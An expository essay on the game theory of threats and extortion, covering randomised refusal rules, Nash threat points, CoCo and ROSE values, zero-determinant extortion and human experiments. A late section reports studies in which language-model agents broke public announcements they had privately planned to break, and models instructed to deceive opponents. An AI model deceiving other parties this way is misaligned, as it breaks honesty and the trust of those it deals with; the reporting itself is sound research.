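If pressing the button gives the threatening player −1, he loses little when the other player refuses, so she has to refuse a third of the time to make the threat unprofitable. If pressing it gave him 3 or more, nothing she did could make him prefer the fair deal.

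Randomising also makes her policy hard to observe. A player who gives in 98.1 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of giving in to thirty threats in a row, so her record would often be identical to a capitulator's. To verify her policy, the Baron needs to read her code or watch a lottery that she cannot rig. The lottery must also bind her, since a Baron who expects her to reconsider will treat her as a capitulator.

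### When she does not know his payoffs

Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs never to give in. A target who knows a little can give in with a probability low enough to be safe in every case she thinks possible. Suppose the Countess knows only that the Baron would lose between 1 and 100 from Nuke. To be safe, she has to use the bound for a loss of 1, which is 2/3. If his loss is 100, she averages −33 when she could safely have averaged −1.9.

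She cannot rely on him to tell her how much he would lose by carrying out his threat, because he has a reason to exaggerate. The more he would lose, the more often she can give in without inviting threats. If he would lose 1 but convinces her that he would lose 100, she gives in 98.1 per cent of the time and he averages 4.89. A threatener usually wants to seem unafraid of carrying out his threat, but against this rule he gains by seeming very afraid, as long as she still believes he will do it.

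### Offers that come back

A commenter on Samin's proposal noticed that it fails if the proposer can try again after a rejection. Suppose the Countess judges each offer separately. The Baron first proposes to keep $9, which she accepts 5/9 of the time. Each time she refuses, he asks for $1 less, until he offers her half. They always reach a deal, but he averages $8.33 and she averages $1.67.

She could resolve to reject every unfair offer after the first. The Baron would then ask for $9 and, if she refused, offer an even split. He would still get 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about $7.22, on average. If she will accept half later, any chance that she accepts less now gives him a reason to ask for more than half first.

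Samin would reject every opening offer from someone likely to improve it, explain this policy, and make counteroffers until the other player will go no further. Only then would she draw lots, once, on the final offer. But a player may return with a better offer for an innocent reason, such as learning that his alternative was worse than he thought. They lose a good trade if she refuses to reconsider, but he can pretend to have learned something if she always does.

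The same problem affects threats. If the Baron can repeat his threat once before pressing Nuke, and the Countess makes a new random draw each time, she will refuse both times in only about one case in 2,800, and his average payoff will be 4.96. To avoid this, she has to make one draw for the whole encounter and keep to it.

### When the players disagree about what is fair

The rule lets players with different ideas of fairness cooperate most of the time. If the Baron sincerely believes he deserves $6 and the Countess thinks he deserves $5, they still reach a deal in about five cases out of six. The disagreement lowers her average from $5 to $3.33, while he still averages almost the $5 he would have received under her idea of fairness.

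A larger disagreement wastes more. If he thinks $9 is his fair share, they fail to agree 4/9 of the time. One of Samin's readers asked whether a player who meets many refusals should revise her idea of fairness, but doubted that she could do so without becoming exploitable. The reader also worried that in complicated dealings, where views of fairness may differ widely, the rule could waste almost as much as never giving in. Samin thought that children still learning from each other might revise their standards, but that an adult dealing with strangers of a very different kind probably should not.

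The bound takes the Countess's fair point as given. If owning a more destructive weapon could move that point in the Baron's favour, he would profit from the weapon even if she followed the rule perfectly, because she would think she owed him the money.

### Nash's variable threats

The Nash bargaining solution measures the players' gains relative to what they get if they fail to agree. In Nash's original 1950 version, those payoffs were fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where the players can make threats.

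In the extended theory, each player first names the strategy they will follow if the talks fail. The payoffs from these two strategies form the *threat point*, and Nash's formula divides the gains over it. (Tennenholtz uses the term differently.) A player therefore chooses a threat for its effect on the final bargain. A threat that would hurt the player who makes it can be worth naming if it would hurt the other player more. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) states that this game of choosing threats always has a unique pair of equilibrium payoffs.

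Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a distinction that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972. Threats are *fixed* if the situation determines what happens if the players don't reach an agreement. They are *variable* if each player can choose a way to retaliate and commit to it. Taking mutual defection as the default means treating the Baron's threat as fixed, while Nash's extended theory lets him replace that default with Nuke.

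That requires a binding commitment. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) acknowledge that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's one-shot setting. They find the problem much less serious when they apply similar reasoning to an infinitely repeated game with contracts.

### The CoCo value

Nash's theory becomes much simpler if the payoffs are amounts of money and the players can pay each other. The players can choose whichever actions produce the highest total and use a payment to divide it. Kalai and Kalai point out that several rival theories, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Selten, all give the same answer in this case, which they call the *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value.

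The CoCo value is based on splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player gets half of the total payoff, so their interests coincide. In the competitive part, the Baron gets half of the amount by which his payoff exceeds hers, and she gets the negative of that amount, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The two parts add up to the original payoffs. A player's CoCo value is their payoff from the best outcome of the cooperative part plus their payoff from the competitive part when both play it optimally.

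Suppose that Nuke now costs the Baron 10 and the Countess 100, whoever presses it.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Half the total | Half the Baron's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Only the Baron defects | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the Countess defects | (0, 5) | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Anyone presses Nuke | (−10, −100) | −55 | 45 |

In the cooperative part, the best they can do is 3 each. In the competitive part, the Baron presses Nuke and gets 45, and nothing the Countess does can reduce it. The CoCo value is therefore

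(3 + 45, 3 − 45) = (48, −42).

In practice both players cooperate, and she pays him 45. Nash's method gives the same result. The threat point is (−10, −100), which totals −110. Mutual cooperation totals 6, so agreeing gains them 116. Each gets half of that, 58, on top of their threat-point payoff.

The Countess would have got 1 from mutual defection, and without side payments even a player who gives in to nuclear blackmail gets 0. With side payments, she has to pay the Baron 45 not to press a button that would hurt him too. If she takes the CoCo value as her fair point, she will pay without thinking of it as extortion.

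The payment depends on the difference between the two losses. If Nuke costs both players 100, neither gains an advantage by pressing it, and the CoCo value is the (3, 3) used as the fair deal so far. Each additional point the Countess would lose transfers half a point from her to the Baron. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor, makes the same point with money. If you acquire a way to hurt someone that they would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles you to $500 for not using it.

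The method looks much fairer in Kalai and Kalai's example of two hot-dog sellers. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first seller earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn more in total if the second went to the airport, but the second would then earn only $80. Under the CoCo value, the first goes to the beach and pays the second $160 to go to the airport, so they end up with $440 and $240. The threat here is just to compete for customers, which both sellers would do anyway.

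### The condition that rewards weapons

Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only solution that meets five conditions. The players' results must add up to the largest total they can reach together. A player who earns more than the other in every outcome must end up with more. Adding a fixed amount to one player's payoff in every outcome must raise that player's result by the same amount. Adding an action that only mixes existing ones must change nothing. A player must never lose by gaining a new action.

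They justify the last condition by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing more options, since a new option may increase the total. Diffractor identified this condition as the one to drop. In a game of Chicken, a sensible opponent will swerve for a driver whose car never had a steering wheel. If somebody gives the driver a steering wheel, the opponent can start to insist that the driver swerve some of the time, so the new option makes the driver worse off. This is Schelling's observation that a player may gain by having fewer choices.

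Diffractor's sketch of the uniqueness proof shows how the condition helps the owner of a weapon. Diffractor starts with a Baron who can only press Nuke, and gives the Countess a second button that produces the CoCo value of (48, −42). She would press it, because −42 is better than −100. When the Baron gets his other actions back, the last condition guarantees him at least 48. The proof can then drop her extra button, because the players could have produced its result without it. The same reasoning guarantees her at least −42. They have only 6 to share, so he gets exactly 48 and she gets exactly −42.

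The step that restores his other actions is doubtful. The Countess may be willing to pay someone who is bound to cause a disaster through no choice of his own, just as she would swerve to avoid a boulder. That does not mean she should pay the same amount to someone who could have defected instead.

### Fallbacks that the players would really use

Diffractor's first alternative changes the fallback, which is the outcome if talks fail. In Nash's theory, the Baron names Nuke only because he knows the Countess will bargain to avoid it. If talks sometimes failed, he would regret his choice. Diffractor therefore required the fallback to be an equilibrium, so that each player's fallback action is a best reply to the other's. The players then choose the actions with the highest total payoff and divide the gain over the fallback equally.

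In the game where Nuke reduces the players' payoffs by 10 and 100, mutual defection is an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1). Cooperating raises the total from 2 to 6, and dividing the gain equally gives (3, 3), so the Baron no longer benefits from having the Nuke option.

But both players pressing Nuke is also an equilibrium, and if they use it as the fallback, they get (48, −42) again. Diffractor also allowed *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and neither gains by deviating from it. A signal that assigns Nuke with probability *r* and defection otherwise gives the Baron 3 + 45*r* and the Countess 3 − 45*r*. Every division between the two extremes is therefore possible, and the players have to bargain over *r*.

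In this game, they could rule out Nuke because defecting weakly dominates it. But Diffractor had no general way to choose among the equilibria and presented the proposal as unfinished.

One commenter doubted that a player has to ignore threats that look irrational once talks have failed. On an updateless view, a policy of carrying out a costly threat may bring the best results overall. The commenter added that players could gain by changing their own preferences before bargaining to shift the equilibrium. For example, a Baron could train himself to enjoy Nuke. They suggested basing the fallback on what actually happens when bargaining fails, but conceded that nobody can observe the conflicts that players avoid.

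### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Like the CoCo value, it assumes that players can pay each other. A coin toss decides which player has the *initiative*, and the value is the average of the two results.

Suppose the Baron has the initiative. He commits to an action, and the Countess would normally respond with whatever is best for her. He can instead pay her just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff, and keep what is left. His *claim* is the most he can keep this way. The Countess then points out that they could do even better by choosing both actions together. She guarantees him his claim and takes the rest.

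In symbols, if *T* is the highest total in the game, the Baron's ROSE value is

(*T* + his claim − her claim)/2,

and the Countess gets the remainder of *T*. The next table works out his claim in the game where Nuke costs him 10 and her 100.

| Baron's action | Highest total she can then produce | Her payoff if she pleases herself | What he can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 4 |
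| Nuke | −110 | −100 | −10 |

His claim is 4. If he defects, the Countess would defect too and get 1, so he pays her 1 to cooperate and keeps 4 of his 5. Mixing his actions does not help him. Her claim is also 4, since she can do the same to him, and pressing Nuke would leave her with −100. If he has the initiative, they both cooperate and end up at (4, 2) after a payment. If she has it, the result is (2, 4). The ROSE value is the average of the two, (3, 3), compared with (48, −42) under CoCo.

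Nuke is useless to the Baron here because it lowers the total as well as the Countess's alternatives. A better weapon wouldn't help him, even a button that took 1,000 points from her and none from him, whatever else they did. If he defected and pressed it, her best payoff would fall from 1 to −999, so she would cooperate in return for a much worse result. But the total would also fall by 1,000, from 5 to −995, and he could still keep only 4. Diffractor proved that adding such buttons, of any strength, never changes the ROSE value. Under CoCo, this button would be worth 500 points to him.

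Yudkowsky's rule for refusing greedy demands is also related. If each player regarded the result of having the initiative as fair, and refused to let the other get more than it allows, each would hold the other to 2 in this game. From (2, 2), they can gain a total of 2 more by cooperating, and dividing that equally brings them to (3, 3).

### What the ROSE value gives up

The ROSE value violates the condition that extra actions never hurt a player. In the Hawk-Dove table, each player gets −100 if both demand and 3 if neither does. If only one demands, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the Baron can only demand, the highest total is 5. His claim is 5, because the Countess would give in without compensation, and hers is 0, so the ROSE value is (5, 0). If he gains the option of not demanding, the game becomes symmetric and the ROSE value is (3, 3), which leaves him 2 points worse off.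 Under the CoCo value, the same option would raise his payoff from 2.5 to 3.

Whether this is a fault depends on how he came to have only one action. If he gave up his other action to get a payoff of 5, a player who uses the ROSE value has to consider the game as it was before he gave it up.

The case for the ROSE value is strongest in a simpler setting, where one player acts and the other can only pay. Diffractor proved that, in this setting, it is the only solution that resists costless weapons, wastes nothing, is unaffected by duplicate actions, gives both players what they could have guaranteed alone, and never penalises the acting player for having more options. The acting player gets exactly what he could have earned by choosing the action best for himself. So if the Baron holds letters whose publication would cost the Countess 100 and bring him nothing, he gets nothing for keeping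 them secret, whereas the CoCo value would give him 50. If a newspaper would pay him 10 for the letters, the ROSE value gives him 10.

The same principle can leave people underpaid for useful work. One reader imagined a baker who will throw away a loaf if nobody buys it. Since he gains nothing by doing so, the customer gets the loaf for about a cent under the ROSE value, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. To cover his costs, the baker has to agree a price before he bakes, when refusing would still save him the dollar. If the customer has only an even chance of wanting bread, she would have to promise to pay about two dollars on days when she wants it.

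### Threats that spare the obedient

Diffractor called the ROSE value threat-resistant because it does not stop every kind of threat. The proof covers weapons that do the same damage whatever the victim does, so it does not apply to nuclear blackmail, where the blackmailer punishes the victim only for refusing.

Suppose the Baron can choose that tactic as a single action, perhaps because he owns a machine that carries it out. The Countess's best payoff is now 0 and the highest total is 5, so his claim rises from 4 to 5. If she has no such machine, the ROSE value changes from (3, 3) to (3.5, 2.5).

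The Baron therefore still gains half a point by building the machine, but he would gain no more if Nuke took a million points from her instead of 100. Diffractor explained that the gain from a conditional threat depends on what the threatener gets from obedience, however much the threat would hurt the victim. The Baron therefore has less incentive to build a worse weapon, but he still has an incentive to build one.

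That protection disappears if his machine's threat can include a demand for money. For example, it could press Nuke unless the Countess cooperates and pays him 40, and cooperate if she does both. Obeying leaves her with −37, which is still better than −100. The total payoff is 6, so his claim is 43, and the ROSE value becomes (22.5, −16.5). A larger demand would give him more, up to the point where she would rather face the explosion. The result depends on whether payments are only a way to settle the bargain or he can also threaten her into paying.

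Ray and Vohra (2024) limit the effect of threats differently, in a theory about groups that can break away from a larger agreement. Their solution must give a group at least what it could get by leaving, but it does not subtract that amount from the payoffs before dividing the gain. A threat can therefore rule out some agreements without shifting the starting point for all the others. In Diffractor's treatment of pure bargaining games, the option of walking away similarly limits how much the other player can demand. Making failure more painful changes the outcome only if it loosens a limit that was affecting the outcome.

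### More than one fair point

Without side payments, the players have no common unit for measuring what each gives up. Diffractor's method creates one from an exchange rate taken from the outcome being considered. An outcome is a *ROSE point* if the calculation, done at that outcome's exchange rate, gives the same outcome.

The standard game already has three such points. One is (3, 3), where the players' payoffs count equally. Another lies between (3, 3) and (5, 0), where the Baron gains 2 points for every 3 that the Countess loses. At that rate, each of his points counts as 3 units and each of hers as 2.

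- The highest total is 15 units, from either (3, 3) or (5, 0).
- If he defects, she can get 2 units by defecting, so his claim is 15 − 2 = 13.
- If she defects, the highest total is 10 and he can get 3, so her claim is 10 − 3 = 7.
- His value is (15 + 13 − 7)/2 = 10.5 units, and hers is 4.5.

Converted back, this is (3.5, 2.25), which the players can reach if he defects against her cooperation a quarter of the time and they both cooperate otherwise. It lies on the line between those two outcomes, so it is a ROSE point. By symmetry, (2.25, 3.5) is a third ROSE point. The Nuke button does not affect any of the three, but the players still have to choose one of them.

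If the Baron insists on 3.5 and the Countess on 3, she can again accept only with some probability. If a refusal leads to mutual defection, she has to accept less than 80 per cent of the time to keep his average below 3. She then averages about 2, a point less than at her own fair point.

Diffractor suggested that the players treat the choice between ROSE points as a new bargaining game and apply the method again. Each round would give them a better fallback for the next, so they would soon be arguing over very small amounts. A reader objected that one stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the last small amount. Diffractor replied that if talks broke down, the players would keep the fallback from the previous round. Diffractor had not proved that the rounds always converge, or that every game without side payments has a ROSE point.

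## What do repeated games and experiments show about resisting extortion?

If the Baron and the Countess play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma many times instead of once, the Baron can pressure her without a Nuke button by making his later cooperation depend on what she does now. She can still guarantee herself an average of 1 by defecting every round, so he can only contest the gain above 1 that cooperation brings.

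In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can claim an unfair share of that gain without the other's agreement. A player's *surplus* here is their average payoff minus 1. The Baron can choose a strategy that makes his surplus a fixed multiple of hers, whatever she does. Press and Dyson called this multiple the *extortion factor*.

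"Extortion" is a strong word for the Baron's strategy. It leaves the Countess no worse off than mutual defection would, and better off if she cooperates, so it counts as an offer under the baseline test. It is more like the randomised plan that exploits her in a single game than like nuclear blackmail.

### How the Baron fixes the ratio

Suppose the Baron wants his surplus to be three times hers. To do this, he needs to remember only the previous round. The table gives his chance of cooperating after each possible result, and the gap between his surplus in that round and three times hers.

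| What happened in the last round | His surplus minus three times hers | His chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 11/13 |
| He cooperated, she defected | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1/2 |
| He defected, she cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is 1/26 of the gap in the middle column, plus 1 if he has just cooperated or 0 if he has just defected. After mutual cooperation, for example, the entry is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13.

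Over a long series, his rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average zero. Each adjustment is 1/26 of the gap, so the gap must average zero too. His average surplus is therefore three times hers. The argument doesn't depend on her strategy, so she cannot change the ratio. Press and Dyson proved the result differently, using a determinant that equals zero for strategies of this kind, so game theorists call them *zero-determinant* strategies.

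If the Countess always cooperates, the Baron ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. He averages

3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73,

and she averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11. If she tosses a coin each round, he averages 2.56 and she averages 1.52, again a ratio of three to one. If she always defects, they both end up with 1.

For an extortion factor of *k*, a fully cooperative Countess leaves them with

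(2 + 13*k*)/(2 + 3*k*) for him and (12 + 3*k*)/(2 + 3*k*) for her.

As *k* grows, his payoff approaches 13/3 and hers approaches 1, the same limit as with the randomised plan.

A longer memory does not help her. Press and Dyson proved that if she bases her choices on the last thousand rounds, some strategy that uses only as many past rounds as his would produce the same average results. Varying her strategy from round to round doesn't change the ratio either.

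The Baron can also fix her average payoff at any value from 1 to 3. If he cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four results in the table, she averages exactly 2 whatever she does. He cannot fix his own payoff in this way. Press and Dyson suggested that two players who understood this could agree to set each other's average to 3. Neither could then gain by defecting, because neither would control their own average.

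### Why a player who adapts gives in

The Baron has tied the two surpluses together, so anything that raises the Countess's payoff raises his by three times as much. If she adjusts her play only to increase her own average, she moves towards full cooperation, where both payoffs are highest. Press and Dyson simulated a player who adapts in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. In every run they tried, the player reached her maximum payoff of 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

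An adapting player of this kind is a capitulator. She treats the Baron's strategy as fixed and looks for the best reply to it. Press and Dyson contrasted her with a player who has a *theory of mind* and realises that he could change his strategy in response to hers. For this second player, the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game. She can withhold cooperation, at some loss to herself, in the hope that he will lower the factor. But if he has fixed his strategy, she can't change it and loses by resisting.

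The threat-ignorer had the same trouble with a Baron who threatens everyone, but here refusing altogether lowers her payoff by only 10/11 of a point per round.

Extortion also fails against itself. If both players use a factor of 3, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. This happens because neither player ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once both defect, they defect in every later round and average 1 each.

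This makes extortion hard to sustain once it becomes common. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found that these strategies are not stable under evolution and change into less coercive ones. According to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never have to play each other. One of their examples is a host species that exploits the organisms living inside it. A world where some people are always Barons and others always Countesses would suit extortion for the same reason.

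### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how many rounds they would play or what kind of opponent they had. The payoffs were the standard ones at 10 cents a point, so mutual cooperation earned each side 30 cents.

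Each student faced one of four programs. The strongly extortionate program enforced a factor of 3, but its adjustments were twice as large as those in the table above, 1/13 of the gap instead of 1/26. The mildly extortionate program enforced a factor of 1.5. The two generous programs ensured that whenever the players fell short of the 30 cents from mutual cooperation, the program fell further short than the student did. Against all four, a student could earn the most by cooperating in every round.

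| Program | Students who faced it | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. The students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. If the students had always cooperated, the strongly extortionate program would have averaged about 37 cents, nearly twice what it earned.

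This also reduced the students' own earnings. Excluding a €10 show-up fee, they earned an average of about 12.8 cents per round against strong extortion, and would have earned about 19 by cooperating fully. Students playing against strong generosity earned 28. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that a student who cooperated 10 per cent less often with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's payoff by 2.9 cents. They described this as costly punishment.

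Against the extortionate programs, students' cooperation rose only from 30.3 per cent in the first ten rounds to 39.7 per cent in the last ten, a change that could be due to chance. Against the generous programs, it rose from 53 to 76 per cent. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those playing generous programs.

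It is less clear whether the students meant to punish anyone. Hilbe and colleagues considered whether the students had lacked time to learn that cooperating earned them more, but argued against this because the generous programs were just as hard to predict and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the students later said that wanting equality had affected their choices. But the students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after their opponent had cooperated, and only 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and the generous ones by cooperating, so students who tended to copy their opponent's last move would cooperate less with the extortionate programs, even if they never noticed the extortion.

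Either way, money alone does not explain what they did. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses data from an experiment with this design, also casts doubt on the idea that people adapt only to raise their own payoffs.

### When resistance fails

Later experiments found conditions in which extortion is profitable. The title of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) gives the opposite ranking to the one found in Kiel and Hamburg. Citing that work, Chen and Fu (2023) note in *Outlearning extortioners* that people may give up punishing an extortioner they know to be a programmed computer. Press and Dyson would expect this of a sensible player, since a program with a fixed strategy will not learn from punishment.

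Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had people play one another. Those who behaved like extortioners beat their partners but earned less from the game than generous players did in a group without bonuses. Their partners often defected in reply, even though this reduced their own earnings. Extortion was profitable only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus for competitive success, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 of the 49 rounds. The Countess can reduce what the Baron earns from their game, but not a bonus that someone else gives him for beating her.

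Unequal power has a similar effect. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), 13 of the 29 stronger players behaved as extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents and their weaker partners averaged 16.1 cents, while both players in the other pairs averaged 22.1 cents. The victims cooperated no less than the other weaker players, and if anything slightly more.

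D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt makes cooperation collapse. Most of the resistance in these experiments therefore occurred where extortion was not part of an equilibrium, which makes it weaker evidence about the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, where (5, 0) is an equilibrium between programs that can read each other.

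### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

The students resisted extortion without a plan. Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies that resist it systematically, and called them *unbending*. They reversed Press and Dyson's set-up, so that the Countess keeps the same strategy and the Baron adapts.

An unbending strategy has to meet two conditions against an extortionate Baron:

- His average payoff must not depend on how sharply he adjusts his cooperation from round to round (the 1/26 in the earlier example). Otherwise he could recover some of his losses by tuning it.
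- His average payoff must fall whenever he raises the extortion factor.

If both hold, he does best by bringing the factor down towards 1, where the two surpluses are equal.

The generous strategies from the experiment qualify. Suppose the Countess plays so that her shortfall below 3 is always twice his. She can do this by cooperating every time after mutual cooperation, 30 per cent of the time after he has exploited her, 80 per cent after she has exploited him and 20 per cent after mutual defection. He plays so that his surplus over 1 is *k* times hers. Each player enforces one equation, and the two equations together determine both payoffs. The table compares the results with the results for a Countess who always cooperates.

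| Baron's extortion factor | If she always cooperates | If she plays the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (3.50, 2.25) | (2.33, 1.67) |
| 3 | (3.73, 1.91) | (2.20, 1.40) |
| 10 | (4.13, 1.31) | (2.05, 1.11) |

If the Countess always cooperates, the Baron gains by being greedy. If she plays the generous strategy, raising the factor from 1 to 3 reduces his payoff from 3 to 2.2. He still gets more than she does, but if he cares about his own total rather than just beating her, he should become fair. Samin's rule for ultimatums uses a lottery to give a greedy opponent less than he would get by asking for half. The Countess achieves the same effect with ordinary moves.

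This lowers her score while he is still learning. At a factor of 3, she gets 1.4 instead of the 1.91 she would have got from full cooperation.

A computer search found another unbending strategy, called PSO Gambler. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, about half the time after being exploited, never after exploiting the other player, and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 2 gets 2 against it and leaves it with 1.5. Two PSO Gamblers get 3 each, and two extortioners get 1 each. From these four payoffs, Chen and Fu calculated that natural selection favours PSO Gambler over the extortioner in any population of three or more. With only two players, the extortioner wins because it always outscores its opponent. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that PSO Gamblers also maintain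 their numbers in spatially structured populations and limit the damage that extortioners do there.

Press and Dyson's result is the opposite of Chen and Fu's only because the two papers hold different players' strategies fixed. In each case, the player whose strategy is fixed gets what they want from the player who adapts. This is another form of the commitment problem, and the mathematics of the repeated game does not determine who should adapt. Hilbe and colleagues summarise earlier theory as finding that extortioners succeed only if they are stubborn or change more slowly than their opponents. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds, and report that the unbending player can still enforce fairness as long as she remains partly unbending.

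If neither adapts, an extortioner with a factor of 3 keeps getting 2.2 points per round and the generous Countess 1.4. Together they get 2.4 points less per round than under mutual cooperation, but both still do better than they would by defecting. In Hawk-Dove, two players who refused to adapt collided and got −100 each.

Chen and Fu acknowledge that a player may find it hard to recognise extortion from a series of partly random moves, and that even one who recognises it may stop resisting too soon because giving in brings a higher payoff. The generous strategy avoids the first problem, because the Countess can play it against everyone without deciding who is an extortioner.

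### Tests with language models

Three recent studies put language models in situations that resemble parts of the Baron's problem. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined announcements. Groups of five AI agents played six different games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The announcements were not binding. The study covered three models, alone and in mixed groups, in 126 conditions with 20 trials each.

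How often a model departed from its announced action depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 per cent of the time in one game and 15.3 per cent in another. The rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Where the rates were highest, the agents had nearly always written the departure into their private plans beforehand.

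Some agents broke their announcements by cooperating rather than exploiting others. In a game about diners who split the bill, each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. The Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which earned them 2.99 each. The GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered expensive meals and earned 2.

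Repetition sometimes reduced the rate of broken announcements. In the same game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second. In other cases the rate stayed above 90 per cent throughout. When Shi and colleagues mixed models, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting payoff differences lasted from the first round through the tenth. A Baron who judged the Countess's sincerity from her behaviour in a different game would learn very little, which supports Schelling's argument that a commitment needs something to make it binding.

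In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read the opposing program before playing. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs and a game about collecting coins. Each program played ten rounds, then the models saw the results and rewrote their code. They rewrote it ten times in all, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The models told to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents.

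They also tested how well models understand such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive names, and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict. If a selective Baron misread threat-ignorers this often, ignoring threats would be a bad design, since it is worthwhile only if he misreads fewer than 2.9 per cent of them. The comparison is rough because a program written to make its refusal obvious should be much easier to read than an average strategy from a library.

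In preliminary tests for their work on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some language models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. These models apparently didn't compare the consequences before giving in, as a capitulator would. The researchers then rewrote their instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to stop them giving in to pointless threats. The later rates of giving in therefore reflect those instructions and are weak evidence of how the models would behave without them.

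### From withheld cooperation to the Nuke button

None of these experiments gave a player an action that ruins both sides, and the stakes were much smaller. A student who refused the strongly extortionate program in all 60 rounds would have given up about 55 points compared with full cooperation. If the Countess refuses nuclear blackmail once and the blackmailer presses Nuke, she falls from 0 to −100. Her refusal also punishes him less efficiently. Each point a student gave up by refusing took three from the program, while each point the Countess gives up takes only 1.05 from the blackmailer, who falls from the 5 he hoped for to −100.

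Players in a repeated game can also change course. The Countess can withhold cooperation for a few rounds, see whether the Baron becomes fairer, and start cooperating again if he doesn't. He can lower his demand after seeing her resist. The single game ends with her refusal and his punishment, which leaves no time for a strategy that relies on gradually teaching the opponent.

The experiments therefore don't establish what share of people would refuse to give in to the Baron, which is the number that matters most to him. If a third refused, like the students who never cooperated with an extortioner in the last ten rounds, threatening everyone with Nuke would bring him an average of −30, while copycat would bring him 2.33. People who will give up a few cents a round to resist an unfair opponent may behave differently when they stand to lose everything, but the threat does better than copycat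 only if more than 98 per cent of them give in.

The students in Kiel and Hamburg also did not know what strategy they faced, whereas nuclear blackmail depends on the Countess knowing the Baron's tactic before she chooses. Researchers could test nuclear blackmail with a single round, an announced program and a real button. At 10 cents a point, pressing the button would take €10 from each player, the same amount the students received for turning up. This would fairly test the payoffs in the table, though losing €10 is much less serious than ruin.
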